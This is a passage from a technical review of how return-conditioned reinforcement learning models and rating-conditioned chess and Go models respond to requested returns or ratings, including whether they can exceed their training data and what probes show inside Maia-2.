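All seven requests lay within the range of the data, so these errors don't measure how RADT behaves beyond it. Forcing a model to use the requested return could in principle make it vulnerable to the collapse seen in RvS. But when Tanaka and colleagues tried to get the highest possible score, RADT reached 93.7 on Hopper medium, compared with 67.6 for the Decision Transformer.

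### How Q-Align DT restores the response

Yang and Zhang ran a wider sweep of requested returns, from that of a robot acting at random to that of an expert, in steps of 100 points with 30 episodes per request. They measured the root-mean-square gap between requested and obtained scores on the D4RL scale. Averaged over nine datasets, the gap was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 9.0 for their own Q-Align DT. It was above 32 for QT and QCS, hybrids that favor high-value actions whatever return the user requests.

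The sweep has the same upper limit for a robot whichever dataset trained the model, so with the medium data it includes many requests that probably no episode reached. These requests add to the gap even for a model that meets every request it can. On HalfCheetah medium, the Decision Transformer's best score is about 43. If it met every request up to 43 and then leveled off, its gap would be about 25. If it scored 43 regardless of the request, its gap would be about 30. The measured gap was 29.2, so its score must have barely depended on the request. Q-Align DT's gap was 12.4, and its highest score on this dataset was 65. A model that met every request up to 65 and then leveled off would have a gap of about 12, so Q-Align DT seems to have followed the request nearly as far as it could.

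For HalfCheetah, the random amounts that Q-Align DT adds to the requested return during training have a standard deviation of 15,000 points. This is more than the distance from random to expert performance, so training constantly covers requests that no episode reached. The HalfCheetah medium score was about 65 at every standard deviation from 1,000 to 50,000 points, but only 43.3 when Yang and Zhang reduced it to 500.

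Their method also adds a convolution layer, which mixes information from neighboring steps, but most of the improvement comes from the penalty on higher requests that lead to lower-valued actions. In a separate comparison, the layer alone reduced the Decision Transformer's average gap from 21.4 to 19.3, the penalty alone to 12.8, and both together to 9.1.

Yang and Zhang prove that, with the penalty, a high enough request makes the model choose the action with the highest estimated value, provided the data cover every action and the value estimates stay fixed. Imitation does not constrain the model's choice when the request is outside the range of the data, so the choice depends only on the value estimates. The model therefore relies on accurate estimates, as dynamic programming methods do.

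This calls for restraint. When Yang and Zhang tried a version that kept rewarding the model for widening the difference in estimated value even when the actions were already in the right order, the score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper medium and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d medium. The estimates are also much less informative where rewards are rare. Their rank correlation with actual returns was 0.94 on Hopper medium but only 0.36 and 0.26 on the two small AntMaze datasets.

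### Requests that combine two numbers

A request can be out of range even when each part of it is common in the data. Suppose a user asks a delivery robot for a high return with few collisions. Of 1,000 recorded episodes, 200 had a high return and 200 had few collisions, but only two had both. The formula divides by the share of episodes that had both, which is 0.2 percent. The network has learned about high returns almost entirely from episodes with many collisions, and about avoiding collisions almost entirely from episodes with low returns.

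If no episode had both the requested return and the requested cost, the formula is undefined again. The network might reach the return but exceed the cost, or keep the cost low but earn little, and its training doesn't determine which. When the cost represents harm, it makes more sense to set the cost first and then ask for the highest return in the data at that cost.

The commands of upside-down reinforcement learning, which specify a return and the number of steps in which to earn it, can fail in the same way. The Decision Transformer has a different problem because it has no input for a deadline. Yang and Zhang took HalfCheetah models trained on 1,000-step episodes and used them, without retraining, to run at a set speed for 200 steps. They note that a model can earn the requested return only later in the episode, which is too late if the episode ends at step 200.

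They therefore tried 40 requests for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, kept the best request for each, and interpolated between the two for intermediate speeds. The score is the negative of the sum of the total deviation from the set speed and a penalty for effort, so higher is better. Q-Align DT scored −142 and the Decision Transformer −765. MACAW, a method trained on the speed task itself, scored −122.

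### Asking for the best return the data support

The remaining approach is to request only returns that the data support. The shortest-path experiment did this by predicting which returns were likely and favoring the high ones. Lee, Nachum and colleagues used a similar rule in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), where a single network played up to 46 Atari games at close to human performance. They multiplied each return's predicted probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the return.

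At the fork, the recorded probabilities of 0, 5 and 10 coins are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If every extra 5 coins multiplies the weight by ten, the program requests 10 coins about 87 percent of the time. It never requests 15, because 15 has a recorded probability of zero.

A real network might mistakenly give 15 coins a probability of one in a million. With the same weights, the program would still almost never request 15 coins. But if every extra 5 coins multiplied the weight by a million, it would request 15 coins about 77 percent of the time. The preference for high returns has to be strong enough to affect the program's requests without magnifying the network's errors.

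Liu and colleagues face a similar choice in R²CSL, their method of asking at every step for the highest return that the data support from the current state. In a large problem, the program has to estimate that return. One option is *expectile regression*, which computes a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. Suppose half the episodes from some state earned 0 and the other half earned 10. With a setting of 0.9, expectile regression gives an estimate of 9. Although 9 is below the maximum, no episode earned it, so the exact formula is undefined there, just as it is for 15.

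*Quantile regression* avoids this by estimating the value that a chosen share of the returns fall at or below. With the share set to 0.9, the estimate here is 10. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a high enough share, this method finds the highest supported return exactly, provided the environment is deterministic and different actions lead to different returns. The share must be higher when the best return is rarer.

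They illustrated this in a small maze where the model had to join two kinds of recorded path. When 10 percent of the episodes reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1 percent did, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed. The best return in these data comes from a good route, but where luck matters, the highest return may come from a lucky gamble, and a higher setting makes that more likely.

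With RvS as the underlying network, R²CSL avoided the HalfCheetah collapse. The quantile version, at a setting of 0.99, scored 42.2 on the medium data and 38.7 on medium-replay, where the fixed request at 110 percent had scored 25.5 and 5.2. Average scores over the nine locomotion datasets depended on the setting:

| Setting | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile | 57.9 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
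| Quantile | 62.1 | 66.9 | 69.3 |

Raising the expectile setting from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changed the average, but the Hopper medium score, which was 57.0 at the lowest setting, fell from 54.5 to 46.4. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to extreme outliers. With quantiles, the average kept rising, mainly because Hopper medium-replay improved from 53.3 to 72.6 and Walker2d medium-replay from 44.9 to 55.6. Good episodes are rare in those two datasets, so a less extreme setting probably missed them.

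## Do chess models play at the rating they are given?

It is easy to check whether a model plays at the rating requested, because it can earn its own rating by playing enough games against rated opponents. In the largest published test, a network that chose moves without search matched its opponents up to a rating of about 2100. When asked to play at 2500, it played more than 300 points below that.

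### How the rating enters the model

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Playing Dumb* that Maia-2 sorts ratings into eleven categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. The vectors alter the queries in the attention layers, which determine how much weight each layer gives to different parts of its input. The same board can therefore lead to different moves at different ratings. But all ratings of 2000 or more share a category, so requests for 2000 and 2800 produce identical play.

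Separate categories also don't encode that 1500 is closer to 1600 than to 1900. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) solved this by having their model, Allie, represent ratings with only two trained vectors. A "weak" vector stands for a rating of 500 and a "strong" vector for 3000, and the program mixes them in proportion to the requested rating. Every game helps train both vectors, whereas few games would be available to train a separate label for each exact rating.

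Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced, uses the same idea on a scale from 0 to 5000. For a rating k, the input is

**e(k) = (1 − k/5000) × e_weak + (k/5000) × e_strong.**

The program represents each player's rating as a vector that mixes a weak vector with a strong one. A rating of 1500 gives 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong, and 2500 gives equal parts. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes this as a walk along a straight line. The program attaches both players' vectors to all 64 squares of the board.

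The formula accepts ratings of 4000 or 5000, but the training games come from people, and the strongest people are rated around 3000, so the data has no examples of how a player rated 4000 would move. Monroe and colleagues balanced the data so that each 100-point band from 600 to 2600 would count about equally, and put everyone above 2600 into one more group.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) accepts requests in plain language. It uses a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and keeps that network's weights fixed. A language model processes the prompt, and a trainable side branch uses the result to adjust the Leela network's calculations. The adjustments start at zero, so before this training the system plays exactly like the Leela network. Siu and Istead generated the training prompts by filling templates with ratings, titles, openings and time limits.

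On a set of blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for all their moves, the Leela network alone predicted 41 percent of the human moves and UniMaia predicted 55 percent. In UniMaia, the requested rating mostly makes a strong policy imitate weaker players. The move probabilities shift fairly smoothly as the requested rating rises. However, requesting a rating far below any in the data makes the play somewhat stronger again, probably because the output then depends more on the underlying Leela network.

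The model in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) accepts free-form descriptions of style, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". Badanin first trained it on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800, then on games that a language model had described. One prompt raised the share of games with queenside castling from 13 to 94 percent. Following a style can weaken the model's play, though. When told to attack at all costs and sacrifice material, it gives up pieces without a plan and loses to an accurate engine. Badanin warns that a lower score under this prompt doesn't show whether the model is attacking as asked or just playing badly.

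With no prompt, the original CHSM8 network played at a rating of 1837 against the Stockfish engine set to 2000. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200 raised this to 1890. Stockfish's settings aren't on the Lichess scale, so these numbers don't show whether CHSM8 is stronger or weaker than the players it imitates.

### Predicting the human move

Researchers usually test these models by counting how often the model's most likely move is the one the human played. On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent of the moves, Allie 55.7 percent and Maia-2 52.0 percent. The original Maia matched 51.6 percent, using whichever of its networks was closest to each player's rating.

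Maia-3's accuracy at predicting moves levels off at around 50 percent for weaker players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so no network could predict them much better. Stronger players are more consistent, and accuracy rises with rating until about 2600, then falls. They leave open whether the best players are less predictable or the network isn't good enough. Larger networks help several times as much with strong play as with weak play, so predictions of strong play can probably still improve.

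Move-matching accuracy does not measure how well a model plays. If a model matches 57 percent of the moves in a 40-move game, about 17 of its choices differ from the human's. Its accuracy is the same whether those moves are all just as good or one of them loses the queen.

The rating input can change the quality of the moves. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. In these positions, it chose the best move 14 percent of the time at settings below 1200 and 89 percent of the time at settings from 1800 to 1999. But they selected the positions for this contrast, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well it plays over a whole game.

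### Playing against people

Zhang and colleagues measured strength directly by having four versions of Allie and the original Maia networks play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They asked most versions to play at the opponent's rating, so a model that played at that rating would score 50 percent. They always asked one version to play at 2500, and it chose its most likely move, while standard Allie picked moves at random according to the probabilities it had learned.

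| Program | Requested rating | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest original Maia | Opponent's, within 1100–1900 | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie | Opponent's | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, likeliest move | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, fixed search | Opponent's | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | Opponent's | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

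The average error is the gap between the program's strength and its opponents' ratings, averaged over groups of players in 200-point rating ranges. On average, each of the five programs played about 190 games against each of the eight groups. Badanin puts the uncertainty of a rating based on 200 games at about 50 points, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

Standard Allie was roughly even with its opponents up to about 2100. Against players above 2400, it scored only 11 percent. Playing the likeliest move raised its strength from 2136 to 2260, a kind of gain that the next section explains, but that is still 240 points below the request. (The 1799 in the same row is probably too low. This version won almost every game against weak players, and a nearly perfect score can't show how much stronger the winner is.)

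The comparison with Maia also suggests that asking Allie for a higher rating added little strength at the top of the range, although the two systems differ in other ways. The original Maia networks stop at 1900, so the one that faced the 2500-rated players had learned from players about 600 points weaker than its opponents. It did as well against them as Allie did when asked to play at 2500.

### Why strong players are hard to imitate

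Strong players calculate before they move, while these networks choose each move in a single pass. Suppose a sacrifice wins in half of the positions of a certain type and loses in the other half, and only looking several moves ahead shows which is which. A strong player sacrifices only when it works. A network that can't do the calculation can't tell the positions apart, so it learns only that strong players sacrifice in half of them. It then sacrifices half the time in both kinds of position and makes the wrong choice half the time. Similarly, the model in the earlier gambling examples repeated choices without the luck that had made them succeed.

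Reports from Allie's opponents fit this explanation. One player, rated 2038, wrote that the model lost a piece through "a bad sacrifice" with no visible purpose. Zhang and colleagues also found that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. Even a model with only a 1 percent chance of blundering on each move will blunder in about a third of 40-move games.

A model can still play strongly when it answers in a single pass. Badanin cites a network with 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without search. In a tournament between programs, a Leela network trained by Monroe and colleagues came out 75 points ahead of it while evaluating each position only once. The Leela network had learned from an engine that searched hundreds of positions before each move. Its training data recorded how much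 of that search went to each possible move, whereas a human game records only the move the player chose, which may have been a mistake.

More human games would probably help a little. When Zhang and colleagues halved Allie's training data, its accuracy in predicting moves fell by one percentage point, while doubling the size of the network raised it by 0.3 points. But Allie's data already came from a full year of Lichess blitz games, and they note that a dataset ten times larger would be hard to build.

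### Adding search

Zhang and colleagues closed the gap by letting Allie look ahead. Allie predicts the next move, who will win, and how long a human would think. A *Monte Carlo tree search* uses the move and winner predictions. It repeatedly follows promising lines of play, estimates the result at the end of each, and shifts its choice toward moves that lead to good results. It also penalizes choices that stray too far from what a human would probably play.

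The adaptive version explores lines in proportion to how long Allie predicts a human would think, so a ten-second move gets ten times as many as a one-second move. It averages 50 lines per move, the number the fixed version always explores. Against 2500-rated players, the fixed search reached a rating of 2318 and the adaptive search 2528. The adaptive version's largest error in any group was 95 points, compared with 351 for standard Allie.

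A test based only on matching human moves would have missed most of the improvement from search. Both kinds of search matched 55.9 percent of human moves, compared with 55.7 percent without search, although the adaptive version was almost 400 points stronger against the best opponents.

Allie with search still learns only from human games, but it is no longer a pure imitation model because it compares moves by their estimated results, much as the hybrid methods in earlier sections used a Q-function. Asking for 2500 therefore worked only after Zhang and colleagues added search, the kind of step that skill conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

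### Ratings above the data

No published test appears to have measured how strongly a chess model plays when asked for a rating higher than any in its training data. Monroe and colleagues report how well Maia-3 predicts human moves, but not how strongly it plays at any rating; the strength figures in their paper are for the separate Leela network. *Chessformer v0* is a small public model that, according to its page, "plays like a 2800" when set to 2800. The results on that page are for predicting moves and solving puzzles, and the model solved 28 percent of the puzzles.

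Allie's results give little reason to expect superhuman play from requesting a higher rating. A request for 2500 was within its training data but produced play at only 2136, so a request for 3500 would have to raise play by 364 points just to reach 2500. Because Allie represents a rating as a mix of two vectors, it is easy to request a rating above any human player's, but as with out-of-range returns, nothing in training determines what the network does there.

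When the requested rating is extremely low, UniMaia partly reverts to stronger moves instead of playing worse. Researchers have observed no other effect of out-of-range requests. UniMaia would be a poor test of extrapolation to high ratings, because if it played better than any human in its data, the strength could come from the Leela network inside it. Maia-3 would be a better choice because it learned only from human games. Its code is public, so a series of matches with requested ratings from 2000 to 5000 should be easy to run.

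### Rating headers in language models

Chess players store games as text. A header before the moves gives the players' names and often their ratings and the result. A language model trained on many such files can continue a game, and the header works as a request for a certain level of play.

An early example is *The Chess Transformer* by Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), which trained the language model GPT-2 on 2.8 million games. Some of the training games began with a header giving the result and both players' ratings. When the model generated new games, the higher-rated player won 70.9 percent of them. The ratings may not have affected the play, because the model wrote the result and the ratings before the first move and may only have learned which results usually appear with which ratings.

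Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play legal and often good chess if it received the moves as a game record with a header. His header listed the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. He wrote that the names and ratings didn't matter much, but that he hadn't tested this.

Carlini also showed that the model predicts how the text continues rather than choosing moves to win. In a joke opening called the Bongcloud, White moves the king forward on the second move, which is a terrible idea. A player who wanted to win would respond by developing their pieces. The model moved its own king forward, one of the worst replies, even though the header rated its side 2800. Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud usually aren't playing seriously and that their opponents often join in,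 which would make the model's reply a good prediction despite being a bad move. Carlsen once played such a game against Hikaru Nakamura.

In another test, Carlini gave the model chess puzzles preceded by either the real game or a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the absurd moves. It may have predicted weaker play because the earlier moves looked weak, or it may have tracked the board less accurately. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the header did not keep the model's play at a high level.

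Later studies allow a rough check of Carlini's remark about the ratings. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model his fixed header for every game, and it predicted 53.7 percent of the human moves, two percentage points fewer than Allie. Siu and Istead used the same collection of games but put the players' real ratings and the time limit in the header. The model predicted 55.0 percent of the moves and Allie 56.4 percent, which narrowed the gap to 1.4 points. The header may not be the reason, because Siu and Istead included the opening moves and Zhang and colleagues left them out. The earlier moves of a game reveal a good deal about the players, which could explain why a header that was wrong for almost everyone reduced accuracy so little. These results measure only how well the model predicts human moves, so they don't show whether a higher rating in the header makes it play better.

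### Go

The Go program KataGo has a network that imitates human players. According to *Matilda* (2026), the network takes the player's strength and era as input. The era matters because top players changed their openings after programs began to beat them in 2016, so equally strong players from different decades choose different moves.

*Matilda* uses this network in its Go experiments and Maia-3 in its chess experiments, where it tries to predict the moves of players rated above 2500. Like Allie, it combines the human model with search, in this case by a chess engine, rather than relying on a high rating input alone.

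## Can a chess model beat every player it learned from?

It can, at least if the players are weak. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built Allie) trained a model on games between people rated at most 1000, and it played at nearly 1500. The model could not be asked for a high rating, because its training text contained no ratings. The improvement came from always playing the move with the highest predicted probability instead of drawing moves at random from the model's predictions.

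### Three models with capped data

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The input was the text of each game's moves and result, one character at a time. The models were given no board or rules, so they had to track the pieces from the text alone. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

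The team first played three levels of the Stockfish engine against the Maia bots on Lichess to estimate the levels' ratings, which were about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level, at several sampling temperatures between 0.001 and 1.5.

At temperature 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has learned. A temperature of τ in effect raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. If two moves have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the first rises to 69 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1. At 0.001, the first move is practically certain.

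At temperature 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of roughly 1500. At temperature 1, neither was better than the best players in its training data. The 1500 model did not exceed its rating cap.

These ratings come from games against engines, while the caps come from games between people, and the two scales can differ a lot. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 270-million-parameter network from the last section was rated 2895 on Lichess against people but only 2299 against bots. If weak players also rate lower against engines, the capped models would be even further above the players they learned from, but nobody has checked this.

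To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model played at temperature 0.001 and used Stockfish to compare its moves with those it would have drawn at temperature 1. At the lower temperature, the model chose the move Stockfish rated best 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The researchers conclude that most of the gain comes from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning.

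### Why exact imitation fails and a vote can succeed

The first section mentioned the proof that an exact imitator can't beat the best of its players. Drawing a move from such a model is like picking one of the players at random and letting that player choose. If three players' moves are worth 40, 50 and 60 points on average, and each player supplies a third of the data in every position, the model averages 50 points. For k players with average scores R₁ to R_k,

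**R(model) = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, R_k.**

An average is never higher than its largest member. More data or a bigger network makes no difference, because the model already fits perfectly.

At a very low temperature, the model plays whichever move has the most support across all the players, in effect taking a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best player at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the majority vote does.

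They give two cases where the vote succeeds. In one, a single player chooses the best move except for random slips, which the vote removes. In the other, each player is an expert in some positions and plays at random in the rest. For example, there might be four such players, each an expert in a different quarter of the positions, and 20 legal moves in each position. The best move then gets a probability of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/20, or about 29 percent, and every other move gets about 4 percent. The vote is always right, although each player alone finds the best move only 29 percent of the time.

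Real players' mistakes are less random. Suppose five players each know the best move in 60 percent of positions and play a wrong move in the others. Drawing moves at temperature 1 finds the best move 60 percent of the time, however their mistakes are related. The result of a vote depends on how much the mistakes overlap:

| Where the players go wrong | What they play instead | Vote finds the best move |
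|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | Each a different wrong move | 93% |
| Independently of one another | All the same wrong move | 68% |
| All in the same positions | Any wrong move | 60% |

In the first row, two players who know the best move are enough to outvote the others, because no wrong move gets more than one vote. A larger group helps in the second row, where 100 players would raise the figure to about 98 percent, but not in the third.

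The capped models write moves one character at a time, so the vote is over each character instead of the whole move. Suppose 40 percent of players would push a pawn to e5 and 45 percent would move a knight, 25 percent to one square and 20 percent to another. The model first writes "N" for knight, then picks the knight move that 25 percent would play, even though more players would push the pawn.

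### Which mistakes survive the vote

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) reports that each Maia network plays above the level of the people it learned from. It compares the network to a committee whose members average out their individual mistakes. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most players make, and Maia still blunders. When a person makes a terrible move, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one example position, the networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move.

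A vote also cannot produce a good move that hardly anyone plays. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

They explain the 1500 model's failure in a similar way. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occur often in the data. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

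This fits their explanation but is fairly weak support for it. There are only three datasets, and common positions come mainly from openings and endgames. The measure also counts disagreement between equally good moves. The 1000 and 1300 models reached about the same strength, although the 1300 model learned from much better players. That could also happen if a network of this size and design could hardly play above 1500 whatever data it was trained on.

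### Is the limit in the data or the network?

An earlier model supports the idea that the network itself limits playing strength. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network of nearly the same design on games with an average rating of 1690. It scored 64 percent against a Stockfish level that he rates at about 1300, which implies a rating of about 1400 for the model. Karvonen suggests that the games may be at a higher level than the model can reach.

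But better data do help a network of this size. Badanin played both models against the base version of CHSM8, with every model choosing its likeliest legal move. Karvonen's network came out 166 points weaker than CHSM8, and the *Transcendence* network trained on players up to 1500 came out 363 points weaker. The two networks have the same number of parameters and both read games character by character, yet the one with stronger teachers is about 200 points better. (Some of that difference may come from longer training, since Karvonen's network processed about five times as much text.)

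Ruoss and colleagues replaced the human choices altogether with estimates from Stockfish. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, about 15 billion estimates in all. Their networks learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

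| Player | Parameters | Rating in their tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 9 million | 2025 |
| Medium network | 136 million | 2259 |
| Large network | 270 million | 2299 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | – | 2711 |

The small network has less than a fifth of the parameters of the *Transcendence* models. Besides its teacher, it has the advantages of receiving the board directly and running once for every legal move. Still, given its rating, 50 million parameters are probably enough to play above 1500. For the capped models, data quality and input format probably matter more than size.

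At the top of the table, the network or its training limits performance. The large network is rated 412 points below the player that supplied its data, which is rated 2711. Going from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger networks would catch up.

A better design closes part of the gap. The Leela network of Monroe and colleagues evaluates the position after every legal move. It reached 2466 on a scale where the large network is rated 2299, with about a third of the large network's computation. Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the engine their network learned from mattered far more than the kind of network that engine used in its search.

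None of these networks beat the engine it learned from. A vote helps less here because a strong engine makes few random mistakes.

### Other ways past the teachers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, dropped the proof's assumption that every player contributes equally in every position. Suppose one player finds the best move in 90 percent of endgames and 30 percent of openings, and another does the reverse. Each is right 60 percent of the time overall. If each supplies 80 percent of the data in the phase they play well, a model that imitates the data exactly is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent of the time, even at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. They prove that, with two experts, it happens only if the better expert in a given situation supplies, on average, more of the data there. In chess this might happen when players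 steer toward openings they know.

One test of the idea used facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. When the experts made independent errors, a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, although each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts. When the experts wrote mostly about what they knew, a model could get nearly everything right with enough experts, even if each knew just 1 percent.

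A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each required facts from two different experts. The model got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose to over 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Another way is to stop imitating and learn from results. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a Leela network trained to imitate a search and had it play against itself, rewarding moves that improved its chances of winning. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved in a large set rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and the share of forced mates in four moves rose from 77 to 81 percent. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

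In 71 percent of the puzzles that the original network failed, it had ranked the winning move second. Learning from results can move that choice to first place, whereas lowering the temperature makes it rarer. But the new training didn't get the network to play winning moves that it had originally given a probability of less than about 5 percent. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points.

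### Asking for a rating and taking a vote

Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer's requests as a different way to surpass the training data. A request can also be combined with a low temperature. Asking for a high rating changes which players' habits the model follows, and lowering the temperature makes it play those players' most common move.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of Allie come closest to measuring the combination. Against opponents rated 2500, the standard version and the version that always plays the likeliest move both had a requested rating of about 2500, so the 124-point gap between them came mainly from the temperature. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 gained more than 400 points, a larger gain, as one would expect if strong players make fewer scattered mistakes.

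Even so, the version of Allie that plays the most likely move lost 75 percent of its games against players rated above 2400. Many of its remaining mistakes probably come from the network itself. In the last section's sacrifice example, the network predicts an even split in strong players' choices, so no single move is most likely.

Badanin ran another such test with Maia-2, set to a rating of 2000 and playing its most likely move. It rated 100 points below the base version of CHSM8, at around 1740 on Stockfish's scale. That scale differs from the Lichess scale, so the match doesn't show whether Maia-2 played at the requested level. Neither test covered several ratings at several temperatures, which would show how much each setting adds to playing strength.

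Imitating a stronger player more closely can make a model weaker. Badanin trained a separate version of CHSM8 on the games of each of 14 famous players, and every version played its most likely move. The version trained on Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, changed the most to fit its player, and its rating fell from 1890 to 1850. The network learned some of Nakamura's preferences, but apparently not the calculation that makes them work.

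## What does the skill or return setting change inside the network?

Maia-2 has the same weights at every rating, yet it may leave a piece undefended when set to 1100 and save it when set to 2000. At 1100, the network might not detect the threat, or it might detect it and still play a bad move. If the rating changes only how the network uses what it has computed, raising it can bring out abilities learned in training but can't add new ones.

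### What Maia-2 computes at low ratings

Jiao and colleagues tested the two explanations with *linear probes*, which predict one fact from a network's internal numbers. Maia-2 represents each position as 1,024 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the opponent threatens the piece on e4. Because this calculation is so simple, high accuracy suggests that the network has already computed the answer.

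The team wrote 172 yes-or-no questions answerable from the board alone, about threatened pieces, forks, pins and open files. For each question, the answer was yes in half of the positions, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes averaged 96 percent accuracy. For a typical question, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the network stores these facts in nearly the same form at both.

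The network's design makes this result less surprising. Maia-2 processes the board first and uses the rating only in its last two attention blocks, which add their output to the existing board representation. The facts would disappear only if those blocks canceled them out.

In the earlier *Maia-2* paper, probes trained to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position did become more accurate as the rating increased. This happened only after the point where the rating enters the network, because the rating can't affect anything before then. Probes for simpler facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, showed no such rise. The two studies agree about simple facts, but an overall evaluation also depends on what could happen several moves later, which none of the 172 questions covers. A low rating may leave the facts intact while degrading the judgments that the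 network builds from them.

### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal numbers at low ratings contain enough information to choose strong moves. They used the positions from an earlier section, where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. For each of 71 concepts, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for every move and contains 8.2 percent of the network's parameters. The training target at every rating was the best move, which Maia-2 already chooses at its highest setting.

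They also tried *feature steering*, which leaves Maia-2's weights unchanged. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites part of Maia-2's activity as a combination of 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. The team found the features most closely associated with each concept, multiplied the strength of up to 20 of them by 2 to 20, and fed the result back into Maia-2. The table shows how often each version chose the best move, in percent.

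| Rating setting | Original | Random features strengthened | Concept features strengthened | New output layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The new output layers reduced blunders from 52.5 to 8.0 percent of moves at the settings where the original network chose the wrong move. Output layers trained only on the network's states at the highest setting still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band, so training them hardly required examples from the weak settings. Steering recovered less, but strengthening random features had almost no effect. Steering changed the accuracy of the probes by less than one percentage point.

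However, both methods give the network a hint. Each output layer dealt with a single concept, and in its test positions that concept was present and the best move addressed it. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move will often be to capture on e5, and an output layer can learn this without judging the position well. On positions chosen for other concepts, the new layers did worse than the original at all but the lowest settings. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept, but it would also happen if each layer had learned a narrow set of likely answers. Either way, we can't tell from the 82.8 percent figure how well Maia-2 would play a whole game.

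The choice of positions also favors a positive result, because the team kept only those where a higher rating had already fixed the mistake. In the 2024 tests, Maia-2 switched once from a worse move to the best one in about 22 percent of positions. The first move was a blunder in about half of the similar positions that Jiao and colleagues collected, so roughly one position in nine would probably qualify. Since the target was always a move that Maia-2 chooses at its highest setting, the experiment can't reveal any ability beyond that setting.

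### Higher ratings use deeper layers

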